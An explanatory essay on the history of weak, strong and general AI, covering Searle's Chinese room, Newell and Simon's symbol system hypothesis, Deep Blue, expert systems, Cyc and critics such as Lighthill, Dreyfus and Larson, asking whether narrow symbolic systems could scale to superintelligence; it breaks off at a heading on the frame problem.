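# Weak AI, Strong AI and Superintelligence: Can Narrow Symbolic Systems Scale?

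## What "weak" and "strong" AI have meant

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people need intelligence for, such as playing chess, diagnosing an illness, proving a theorem or holding a conversation. Researchers have tried very different approaches since the 1950s, and people who argue about where the field is heading often sort the resulting systems into two kinds. "Weak" or "narrow" AI does one job. The usual examples are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from human specialists. "Strong" or "general" AI would reason about any subject and adapt to problems nobody had prepared it for. Many people claim that systems like Deep Blue can never develop into superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond that of humans,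 however much computing power they are given.

The claim may well be right, but it is hard to judge as stated because "weak" and "strong" can mark three different distinctions. The first is between a simulation of a mind and a real one, and the second is between a system with a single skill and one with many. The third, a looser usage, is between programs that people write by hand, using symbols and rules, and programs that learn from data. Showing that Deep Blue is weak in one of these senses does not show whether it is weak in the other two.

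### Searle's two theses

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for two views about what computers contribute to the study of the mind. According to weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, the computer is a very powerful tool that lets psychologists state their hypotheses more precisely and test them more rigorously. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this view, the computer literally understands things, and the program is therefore itself the explanation of how people think. Searle raised no objection to weak AI in the paper, which he wrote to argue against strong AI.

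Weak AI in this sense is a thesis about research, not a kind of machine. Suppose a psychologist writes a program to model how people follow stories and compares its answers with those of human readers. If she treats the program as a way of testing her theory, she is doing weak AI. If she also claims that the program understands the stories, and that people understand them by the same process, she is doing strong AI with the same program. So asking whether "weak AI" could scale up to superintelligence makes no sense in Searle's vocabulary, because more computing power can improve a program but cannot turn the weak claim about it into the strong one.

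The strong AI that Searle criticized in 1980 was a claim about hand-written programs that manipulated symbols, the kind of program now popularly called "weak" AI. His main target was the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he leaves angrily without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but Schank's program could answer that he didn't, because its programmers had given it a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Searle said his argument applied equally to SHRDLU and ELIZA, two other well-known programs of the period. He also cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, as having claimed in 1963 that computers have exactly the kind of cognition humans have.

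In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man follows rules for matching Chinese characters and produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. If Searle's objection is sound, it applies to a program of any ability, including one that outperforms every living person at intellectual tasks.

### How the words became names for machines

The meaning of "weak AI" has partly changed in *Machines, minds and computers*, a free online course from the Open University. The course quotes Searle's definition of strong AI, but its summary of weak AI describes a practical programme for building computer systems that behave intelligently, whether or not they work the way people do. It adds that such systems are likely to be quite narrow in scope. Searle's own meaning, the computer as a tool for psychology, comes last, as something weak AI can also be. Narrowness does not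 appear in Searle's definition. It seems to have been added because the systems engineers were building were narrow, and engineers who made no claims about minds needed a name for their work.

By 2005 the meanings of the terms had drifted further. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes a *Forbes* essay in which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defined "narrow" AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks, such as routing e-mail, diagnosing heart disease and landing aeroplanes. He described "strong" AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence". Both definitions describe what a machine can do, without mentioning understanding.

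That change made computing power relevant, as it could not have been for Searle. Kurzweil estimated that ten quadrillion calculations a second would match all the regions of the brain, and he expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020. In the extract reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he goes on to say that the controversy had moved to the algorithms, so he did not think hardware settled the matter. Still, once "strong" means a level of ability, anyone can ask how much hardware it takes to reach that level, and whether a given type of program would ever reach it.

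Both meanings are still in use. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gives "strong AI" as another name for general AI and treats "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms, but notes that some academic sources reserve "strong AI" for programs that are sentient or conscious. That academic usage has shifted slightly from the 1980 paper's definition, which refers to understanding and other cognitive states and does not single out consciousness. Two people can therefore agree that strong AI is impossible when one means that no computer will ever feel anything and the other means that no computer will ever do a lawyer's job.

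The distinction between narrow and general AI is much older than the labels. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's essay *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), written after Kasparov's defeat, traces it to René Descartes. Descartes proposed that we could tell a person from a clever automaton by trying to hold a conversation with it and by seeing how many different things it can do. A machine might beat people at the job it was designed for, but the same design would stop it from doing anything else. Van Gelder gives the modern example of a machine that shears sheep better than any human but cannot knit a jumper. Today, narrow AI means a system that performs one task or a small family of tasks, and general AI means a system that handles most of the cognitive tasks a person can. There is plenty of room between the two, which matters for classifying today's systems.

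### Programs people write and programs that learn

The remaining distinction concerns how a system came to behave as it does. Symbolic AI uses rules, logic or search to manipulate explicit representations that a human can read. Schank's story program, with its written-out account of a visit to a restaurant, is an example. An expert system is a symbolic program that reasons with if-then rules its builders got from human specialists. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, used such rules to diagnose bacterial infections. Search means working through possible sequences of steps to find a good one, as when a chess program examines its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on.

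A learned model, by contrast, gets its behaviour from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure fits to data or experience, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. A familiar example is software that matches travellers' faces against their passports. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* distinguishes this and similar software from Deep Blue and from Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, on the grounds that the newer systems learn by trial and error. A hybrid system combines a learned model with explicit search, with rules, or with a formal checker that verifies its output.

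The definition of symbolic AI doesn't limit it to one task. Newell and Simon named one of their early programs the General Problem Solver, and they meant the name seriously. People came to associate symbolic AI with narrow AI because most of the symbolic programs that worked well were narrow. That association comes from history, and anyone making the claim about superintelligence needs to establish whether there is also a deeper reason for it.

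### Why superintelligence has to be broad

In an essay usually dated to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1966). His argument depends on the word "all" because designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed everyone only at chess would not start this process, because playing chess doesn't involve designing machines.

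The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work made "superintelligence" the usual term, requires slightly less than Good did. He describes intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains", and he concedes that this is vague. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks was critical of Bostrom's project, but he saw that the definition had to require breadth because machines have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess (Wilks, 2019).

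One version of the claim is therefore true by definition. A program that only plays chess is not a superintelligence, even if it plays perfectly. But this tells us very little about symbolic AI, since it is equally true of a learned program that only plays chess. The more interesting version is that a system built from hand-written symbols and rules could never become broad enough to qualify.

### Why everyone talks about chess

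Deep Blue holds a central place in arguments about superintelligence, even though a chess program is obviously narrow, because many people had expected chess to be a test of general intelligence. The historian Nathan Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) that Europeans had for centuries treated the game as the summit of intellectual accomplishment and taken skill at it as a sign of general intelligence. Chess also suited computers. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play, observed in 1950 that chess has sharply defined moves and a sharply defined goal, and that it is neither trivially simple nor hopelessly hard. A board of 64 squares is also easy to describe to a digital machine.

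Researchers took success at chess as a sign of much broader intelligence. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote a chess program, NSS, in the late 1950s, and in 1957 Simon forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. The three wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (Ensmenger quotes the line from a 1973 article by Simon). In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that was only a chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and moods, and might answer a request for a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who quotes the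 passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembered finding it far-fetched even at the time.

A more modest view of chess has lasted better. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, popularised the saying that chess is the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did their early experiments. McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credits the phrase to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have come up with it in the mid-1960s to placate physicists annoyed at how much of their computer time he was spending on chess. Geneticists studied fruit flies because they breed in two weeks and thousands can live in a bottle, which makes experiments on heredity quick and cheap. Chess was supposed to reveal something about thinking in the same way, and on this view a winning program was valuable only if its builders learned something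 general from it.

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, but it could not play draughts. Davis, writing after an earlier match that Kasparov won, had already observed that the machine rested on "the narrowest possible principles" and could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". In his review *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have done if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, producing some science but mainly very fast flies. Early programs, he noted, had picked out promising moves for closer study, as people do, but programmers gave this up around 1969 because checking every move worked better on faster machines. Checking every move was feasible because a chess position offers only about forty. McCarthy asked readers to imagine the same game on a board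 32 squares wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, because they split a problem into parts, while the programs of the day would no longer be able to search deeply.

So champion chess did not imply general intelligence. Shannon had foreseen in 1950 that a successful program would force people either to admit that machines think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". Van Gelder took the first option and argued that Deep Blue had real intelligence, though only in one formal domain. Hofstadter took the second. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asks in an extract from Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, arguing that we learn nothing from it about how people play. Neither disputed that a machine with no general ability had reached the top of a famously intellectual game. Deep Blue therefore became the standard example of a narrow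 system, and it is good evidence that a system can have superhuman skill without breadth. The match had no bearing on whether the same sort of machinery could also produce breadth.

### Deep Blue was not an expert system

People who make the claim about superintelligence often mention Deep Blue and expert systems together, and some treat them as the same thing. *Expert Systems*, a page on Swarthmore College's computer science site, calls chess programs "the quintessential expert systems" and Deep Blue the most famous of them. Its definition requires only that an expert system solve problems on its own in a small domain. This also covers assembly-line robots and machines that read aloud to blind people, which makes "expert system" another term for narrow AI.

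In the ordinary technical sense the two are close to opposites. An expert system has a large stock of rules and does little searching: it matches the rules to the case in hand and draws the conclusion they lead to. Deep Blue won by searching. Its 256 special processors could consider, by van Gelder's figure, almost a quarter of a billion moves a second. The two kinds of program also have different ancestries. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, lists game-playing and medical diagnosis as separate strands of development in the field, each of which a historian could follow on its own. (Newell was dividing the field by task there and not by technique, so this is supporting evidence and no more.)

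The mistaken view is partly true. Deep Blue's team included an international grandmaster, and van Gelder insists that its software contained a vast amount of real chess knowledge. Davis wrote that the program contained astonishingly little knowledge of chess, and that it could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, or what checkmate is. I think these descriptions are compatible.

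The two descriptions are compatible.

The grandmaster's knowledge shaped how the program searched and scored positions, and the program could not use it for anything else. Expert systems had a similar limitation. McCarthy remarked that MYCIN could diagnose infections without knowing what a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital is.

The difference in technique affects how much a program gains from more computing power. A faster processor lets a search program look further ahead, but it does much less for an expert system that lacks a rule it needs, because someone still has to write the rule. A decisive objection to expert systems may therefore not apply to search programs, and vice versa.

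### Four systems, three distinctions

The table below compares Deep Blue and MYCIN with two later systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The language model represents the systems behind the chatbots of 2026, which learn from enormous quantities of text. The column on understanding gives Searle's answer, which many philosophers reject.

| System | Does it understand anything? (Searle's answer) | Narrow or general? | Hand-built or learned? |
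|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | Narrow: one game | Hand-built: search, with chess knowledge from experts |
| MYCIN | No | Narrow: bacterial infections | Hand-built: if-then rules from specialists |
| AlphaZero | No | Narrow: three board games | Hybrid: a learned network guides a search |
| A 2026 language model | No | Broad; people dispute whether it is fully general | Learned |

Searle's column classifies every system the same way, from a chess machine to a chatbot, because he aimed his argument at anything that runs a program. Making either a thousand times more capable would not change its classification.

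The other two columns agree for three of the four systems, which probably explains why people so often treat the two distinctions as one. Deep Blue and MYCIN are narrow and hand-built, and the language model is broad and learned. The language model is clearly not a one-task program, but its exact place between narrow and general is open to argument. In 2023, people were already disputing whether GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of general AI, and stronger successors have not ended the dispute.

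AlphaZero is the exception, because it learned its skill but cannot discuss poetry any more than Deep Blue could. Chess programs have also become stronger without becoming broader. Writing about AlphaZero in *Science*, Kasparov noted that a smartphone chess app can now be stronger than the machine that beat him, and the app still only plays chess. Learning therefore does not guarantee breadth, and a narrow system was not necessarily built by hand.

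The table includes no system that is both hand-built and general, because nobody has made one. People who hold that narrow symbolic systems can never scale to superintelligence believe there is a reason nobody has, and that no amount of computing power will make such a system possible. The founders of symbolic AI expected to build one themselves, and they had arguments for why they could.

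## The case that symbols and search are enough

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the best-known version of those arguments in 1975, when they received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), proposed that all general intelligence rests on manipulating symbols, and that a machine able to do this has the basic equipment for general intelligence. They compared the idea to the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for, though they still had to find the particular germs. They also said that their own idea could be false and that only evidence could settle the matter.

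### The physical symbol system hypothesis

A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into structures called expressions. It can create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates a thing if the machine can use the expression to affect that thing or to behave in ways that depend on it. A route planner's entry for a closed bridge designates the bridge, because the program's routes change when the entry does. An expression can also designate a process, which the machine can then carry out. Newell and Simon pointed out that all general-purpose computers come close to fitting this description.

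Their hypothesis was that a machine of this kind has "the necessary and sufficient means" for acting with general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any physical symbol system "of sufficient size can be organized further to exhibit general ...". By general intelligence they meant the ability to behave sensibly in any real situation, as people do, within some limits of speed and complexity.

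The second half is a prediction about scaling, on the conditions that the machine is big enough and that its symbols and processes are organised in the right way. Adding processors to Deep Blue meets only the first condition. Newell and Simon could therefore have agreed that Deep Blue would never do anything except play chess, and still have denied that symbolic AI has a ceiling. They expected two resources to limit progress over the next quarter of a century, computing power and the supply of talented young researchers, and said the second was probably more important.

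The hypothesis also stops at human scope. Anyone who wants superintelligence from it needs a further step, such as Good's intelligence explosion.

Newell and Simon cited twenty years of programs as evidence for sufficiency, including chess programs that had gone from merely legal play to competing with serious amateurs. For necessity, they cited psychological work in which researchers recorded people thinking aloud and then wrote programs that solved problems in the same way. They also cited the lack of any rival theory specific enough to run on a computer. The evidence on breadth was weaker than the evidence on skill. They acknowledged that each major new undertaking required substantial system-building, so the field was widening its range largely by writing more programs.

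What the hypothesis means depends on what counts as a symbol. If every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory counts, it means only that a digital machine can be intelligent. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in the article *Physical symbol system*, call sufficiency on that reading "a given, unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". An intelligent neural network running on ordinary chips would confirm the hypothesis, as would almost any other intelligent program. But Newell and Simon explicitly went beyond the familiar point that a universal computer can perform any computation someone can specify. They were making a claim about how an intelligent machine has to work inside.

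On the stronger reading, a single generally intelligent system would refute necessity if analysis showed that it contained no symbols that designate anything. Sufficiency is much harder to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed symbolic program was too small or badly organised. Realistically, the most critics could produce is a long run of failures together with a rival method that works. Such a method would also remove the argument from the lack of rivals.

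### Intelligence as search

Newell and Simon's second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. On their account, stating a problem means supplying a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. The system then creates and modifies candidates until one passes the test. For a four-digit lock, the test is whether it opens and the generator is any procedure for dialling codes. A search could simply try all 10,000 codes, but a heuristic search might start with the birth years of the owner's family, using a rule of thumb that usually saves effort but is not guaranteed to.

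Rules of thumb matter because most searches branch. A program that has 30 options at every step and looks six steps ahead faces 729 million sequences, but only 729 if it can reliably pick out the three options worth considering at each step. Newell and Simon saw intelligence as this ability to use information about a problem to avoid searching, so in their view examining more possibilities did not make a program more intelligent. They noted that chess programs sometimes searched trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred.

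They therefore warned against relying on the brute force of "even the biggest and fastest computers" to make up for a program's ignorance. They said no theory ruled out playing good chess that way, but experience had made it look much less promising. Deep Blue later proved them wrong about chess. But it is an awkward example of the symbolic programme they helped found, because it won largely by brute force.

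### The General Problem Solver and the bananas

Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw first developed the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Its main technique was means-ends analysis. The program compared the current state with the goal, found a difference, and chose an operator (an available action) that reduced it. If the operator's conditions were not yet met, meeting them became a new subgoal.

*G.P.S. (continued)* (Rapaport, 2001) reproduces a small example from a 1971 textbook by James Slagle. A monkey is at place 1, a box is at place 2, and some bananas hang out of reach at a third place. The program has four operators. WALK takes the monkey to any of the three places. MOVE BOX takes the monkey and the box to any place if they are together and the monkey is on the floor. CLIMB puts the monkey on the box if they are in the same place. GET BANANAS works only if the box is under the bananas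 and the monkey is on the box.

The program compares the start with the goal and finds a difference in what the monkey is holding. Only GET BANANAS can change that, and neither of its conditions holds. The programmer has ranked the differences by difficulty, with the box's position harder to change than the monkey's, so the box becomes the first subgoal. MOVE BOX would put it in the right place, but the monkey is not beside it. That creates a further subgoal, which WALK can achieve at once. The program can now work back up through its unfinished goals, and it passes through the five states that Rapaport lists:

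| Operator applied | Monkey | Box | Monkey's hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | place 1 | place 2 | empty |
| WALK | place 2 | place 2 | empty |
| MOVE BOX | under the bananas | under the bananas | empty |
| CLIMB | on the box | under the bananas | empty |
| GET BANANAS | on the box | under the bananas | bananas |

The ranking saves effort because a program that dealt with the monkey's position first might have the monkey climb the box at place 2, and the monkey would then have to get down again before it could move anything.

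Nothing in this procedure is specific to monkeys. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a core that dealt only with abstract "objects", "operators" and "differences", plus a separate package of facts and routines for each subject. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the package for symbolic logic 2,100, and the one for a river-crossing puzzle 900. Those were the only two complete packages in that version, but the design supports the case for scaling because a new subject needs only a modest addition to the same reasoning core.

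However, a person had to write each addition. In the monkey puzzle, someone had already decided that positions and hands matter and that the colour of the box does not. Newell and Simon illustrated how much can depend on such choices with a puzzle about covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take what they called heavenly patience. But the missing corners are the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done. They did not know how a program could find that way of looking at the problem, and they described the subject as largely unexplored.

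### From search to knowledge

By the 1980s many symbolic researchers had concluded that general methods like those of GPS mattered less than knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) kept the symbol system hypothesis, which they called an article of faith, and argued that a program's competence comes mainly from how much knowledge of its subject it contains. Feigenbaum had helped build DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In one problem the geometry of space allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how atoms bond cut these to 14,715,814, and rules for interpreting two kinds of measurement, with some basic chemistry applied in between, left one. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that the alternative to consulting chemists in 1965 was to wait until perhaps 1995 for a machine with 43 million processors.

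They therefore argued that on a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially, faster or more parallel hardware divides the running time by a constant, while knowledge may reduce the exponent. They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, and their first example was beating all humans at chess. Deep Blue did this ten years later, and their forecast was better than Newell and Simon's.

Expert systems had plenty of specialist knowledge but failed badly outside their specialities. Lenat and Feigenbaum said that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots had measles. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in some distant subject, and a program would need a great deal of common sense to do either. Even reading depends on common sense. Anyone told that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington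 was saddened can infer that Wellington outlived him.

So they proposed to supply the common sense, in three stages:

- People would write a broad store of knowledge by hand, one piece at a time.
- Once the program knew enough to understand text, it would learn faster by reading than people could type.
- When it reached the limits of what humanity knows, it would carry on by making discoveries of its own.

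The plan depends on their claim that learning speeds up as knowledge accumulates, because a learner makes sense of new things by relating them to old ones. Lenat blamed the limits of his own discovery programs, AM and Eurisko, on how little knowledge they started with. The hand-written stage would need under a million "frames", or structured entries. It would take about 200 person-years of work over a decade and cost $50 million. One supporting estimate, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, was 800,000, based on a person storing four lasting memories an hour over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. After two decades, the system was to have knowledge as broad and deep as a human's. They expected that people and such machines working together would then surpass any unaided human, and that later "wonders" would follow which they did not think anyone could yet imagine.

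Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument is the most direct case that a hand-built system could grow into something like superintelligence. It has a serious answer to the objection that nobody can write down everything, which is that people need to write only the initial knowledge from which the system grows. Lenat and Feigenbaum were also unusually open about their confidence. They thought the evidence for the importance of specialist knowledge was overwhelming, the evidence for breadth strong, and the basis for their three-stage plan only moderate.

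They insisted that an experiment must be able to prove its designers wrong, and their plan meets that standard better than the 1975 hypothesis does. The plan fails if a knowledge store of about the planned size brings no marked improvement, or if people are still typing in facts long after the program should have been learning mainly by reading. Cyc, the project Lenat was already running, would test this. The plan also fails if a program acquires broad competence without the hand-written seed. They mocked that hope ("If only our neural net were big enough") as the dream of people who wanted the world to be simpler than it is. Today's language models suggest that they were wrong to dismiss it. But those models contain an enormous amount of knowledge, so they count much more against starting with hand-written knowledge than against the idea that competence requires knowledge.

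### What explicit rules still offer

The general arguments for explicit symbols don't depend on either programme succeeding. Newell and Simon used the equation AX + B = CX + D as an example. A program can solve it by subtracting CX from both sides, then subtracting B, then dividing by A − C. The procedure works for all numbers where A and C differ, including numbers nobody has tried, because the rule applies to the form of the equation. Each step also leaves the solution unchanged, so we can prove that the answer is right without checking individual cases.

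People can also inspect explicit rules. Expert systems could display the chain of rules that led to a conclusion, and a specialist who disagreed could find the faulty rule and correct it. Combining rules produces further inferences. Lenat and Feigenbaum calculated that a million entries, taken in pairs, allow a trillion one-step inferences, most of which no programmer would have thought of.

Each of these advantages has a limit. A proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from the rules, but not that the rules are true of the world. Combining rules also proved harder in practice than in arithmetic. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves reported that attempts to join large expert systems had failed because each system simplified the world in its own way. A factory scheduling system, for example, might treat a milling machine as a single item on a list, so it could not work out which jobs the machine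 could still do after someone drilled a hole in its base plate. Their remedy was to give systems more common sense, which was the aim of Cyc.

### What the defenders now concede

Few researchers still expect hand-written symbols to be enough. In 2023, the year he died, Lenat wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone. The paper lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy system should have, including explaining its reasoning, and argues that language models fall short on many of them. It proposes combining language models with Cyc. A language model could suggest new facts and rules for Cyc, and Cyc could check the model's statements and trace the reasons for them. Lenat was now willing to let a learned model do much of the reading that the 1987 plan had assigned to the symbolic program once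 people had written the seed.

Marcus and other supporters of "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit reasoning, have kept to roughly this position. In 2025 Marcus argued that the leading chatbots had already moved towards this approach by running ordinary computer code. In effect, neurosymbolic researchers no longer hold, as the 1975 hypothesis did, that explicit symbols are sufficient for general intelligence, but they still hold that reliable general intelligence needs them. It would count against their view if a purely learned network, without running code or using an outside checker, reasoned as dependably as a rule-based program on problems unlike any in its training.

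## The case that narrow symbolic systems cannot scale to superintelligence

Long before Lenat and Marcus proposed joining Cyc to language models, critics were arguing that hand-written symbols would never be enough for general intelligence and that faster computers would not help. Few of them laid the argument out in steps. This reconstruction covers most of what they have said:

1. A superintelligence must far exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains, including ones its builders never prepared it for.
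2. A hand-built symbolic system can cope with a domain only if it has suitable representations, rules and heuristics for that domain.
3. More computing power lets the system search further and draw conclusions faster, but does not supply representations, rules or heuristics that are missing.
4. People cannot write them for every domain.
5. The system cannot produce them for itself.
6. Therefore no hand-built symbolic system will become a superintelligence, however much computing power it has.

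The conclusion follows if the premises are true. A superintelligence must be broad by definition. The premise that a symbolic system needs something specific to each domain fits the history of the General Problem Solver, which could do nothing with a new subject until somebody wrote a package for it. The other premises can all be disputed. Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 plan assumed that people could write enough to get a program started and that the program could then acquire the rest. A fast enough computer might also find missing rules by trying every possible one, so the argument depends heavily on how much computing power "however much" covers.

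### Three things the claim can mean

The mildest version of this claim is that more computing power makes a one-task program better only at that task. Deep Blue's program generates chess moves, so on a faster machine it generates better chess moves. The relevant evidence is how faster hardware has affected the strength of game programs and the range of tasks they can do. Refuting the claim would require a program that became able to do a new kind of task without anyone changing its code.

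The practical claim is that no hand-built symbolic system, even one designed for breadth, will reach superintelligence with any computing power people could obtain. The relevant evidence comes from serious attempts to build broad systems by hand. We would want to know what they cost, whether each addition became easier or harder as the system grew, and whether any symbolic program kept improving its own methods for long. Failures would make the claim more probable but could not prove it, because a single success would refute it.

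The in-principle claim is that no symbolic search could reach superintelligence, even with unlimited computing power. Experiments can't settle this, because nobody has an unlimited computer. A mathematical argument could, for example by proving that some search procedure would find intelligent behaviour if it ran for long enough.

People often establish the claim about scope, which is nearly obvious, and then assert one of the other claims without supporting it. The critics who shaped the argument mostly meant the practical claim.

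### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He based his survey on two months of reading and correspondence, and the council published it with replies from researchers. In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) disagreed about much of the field, but Lighthill's survey reduced British support for AI for almost a decade.

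Lighthill identified one general cause of disappointment, the combinatorial explosion. As a program's knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively. He reported that the researchers most involved in automated theorem proving said the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He admired SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about coloured blocks on a table, but it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to hold a slow conversation about the blocks. He expected the explosion to prevent the same methods from coping with a much wider subject.

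In his view, building human knowledge into a program for a specific problem did work. Chess programs had reached the standard of English county club players this way. He wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human." People had devised the formula for judging positions, and the machine looked a few moves ahead quickly and reliably.

Newell and Simon would have agreed that blind search fails, which is why they emphasized heuristics. Lighthill's challenge to them was about where those heuristics come from. If people have to supply them, every new domain requires more human work, which a faster computer does not reduce. The objection would be much weaker if a program could develop good heuristics for itself. Lighthill knew that researchers hoped for this, but he found efficient methods of learning "somewhat elusive".

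Critics at the time objected mostly to Lighthill's treatment of the field. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that Lighthill had failed to recognise that basic AI research had a clear aim of its own, to find general principles underlying intelligent behaviour. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject and referred to no specific papers. These objections leave the problem of combinatorial explosion unsolved.

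Lighthill reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system able to learn from a large knowledge base, and nobody did. He declined to speculate about later dates. His more specific judgements had mixed success. He thought machine recognition of handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but by the time Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), post offices were routinely using it to sort mail.

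### The tree and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI for half a century, starting in the 1960s. Some of his early arguments were easy to mock. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, picked out his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus's criticism of how researchers measured progress has lasted better. He accused them of the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the belief that any improvement in a program moves it along a continuum that ends in real AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

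In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that she thinks lead to overconfidence about AI. The first is to assume that when a machine does something amazing in a narrow area, the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI. Her examples are Deep Blue, which admirers hailed as the first step of a revolution; IBM's Watson; and GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose promoters called it a step towards general intelligence.

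The monkey does get a few metres nearer to the moon, which usefully shows that a measure can improve along a route that never reaches the goal. But the comparison works only if the route ends well short of the goal, which symbolic researchers would deny. It also doesn't distinguish hand-built systems from learned ones. Mitchell's list includes both, and GPT-3, one of the learned systems on it, looks much more like a genuine step now that its successors handle such a wide range of tasks.

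*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the tree with Mount Everest and warns that people can also make the opposite mistake, wasting effort on the main problem when work on neighbouring ones would eventually make it tractable. Bostrom similarly says that many narrow systems contain search algorithms, planners and other parts that might be useful in a general one. A part of Deep Blue could therefore contribute to general AI even if Deep Blue itself could never develop into it.

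A separate question is whether narrow and general intelligence lie on one scale. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, whose writers fear superintelligence, accepts that humans are immensely more general than Deep Blue but treats generality as a matter of degree. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Susan Schneider rejects the assumption that AI must progress in a line from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence, because a "savant" system can be far above people at some things and far below them at others. If she is right, a system's best performance is a poor guide to its breadth, and AI could reach superintelligence without first reaching human level in everything.

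### Larson's missing kind of inference

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, gave a more specific reason to expect that narrow systems will not scale to general intelligence. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) he distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are, and hand-built systems do it well. Induction generalises from examples, as learned models do. Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, means guessing at an explanation. Someone who sees a wet street might guess that it has rained, but would think of a burst pipe if the next street were dry. Larson argues that general intelligence depends on abduction, which cannot be reduced to deduction or induction and which nobody knows how to program. He therefore regards successes in narrow AI as easy gains rather than progress towards general intelligence.

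Symbolic programs have been making inferences of roughly this kind since the 1960s, but only within limits their builders set on what could count as an explanation. DENDRAL looked for the molecule that would explain a set of measurements, and MYCIN looked for the infection behind a patient's results. DENDRAL could not propose a faulty instrument unless somebody had written that possibility in. Larson's difficulty is about choosing among explanations nobody has listed, and more computing power helps only if the program has some way of generating them. He has identified something that hand-built systems did badly, but his 2021 claim that "nobody knows how" describes the state of research and doesn't prove that it can't be done.

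### The frame problem

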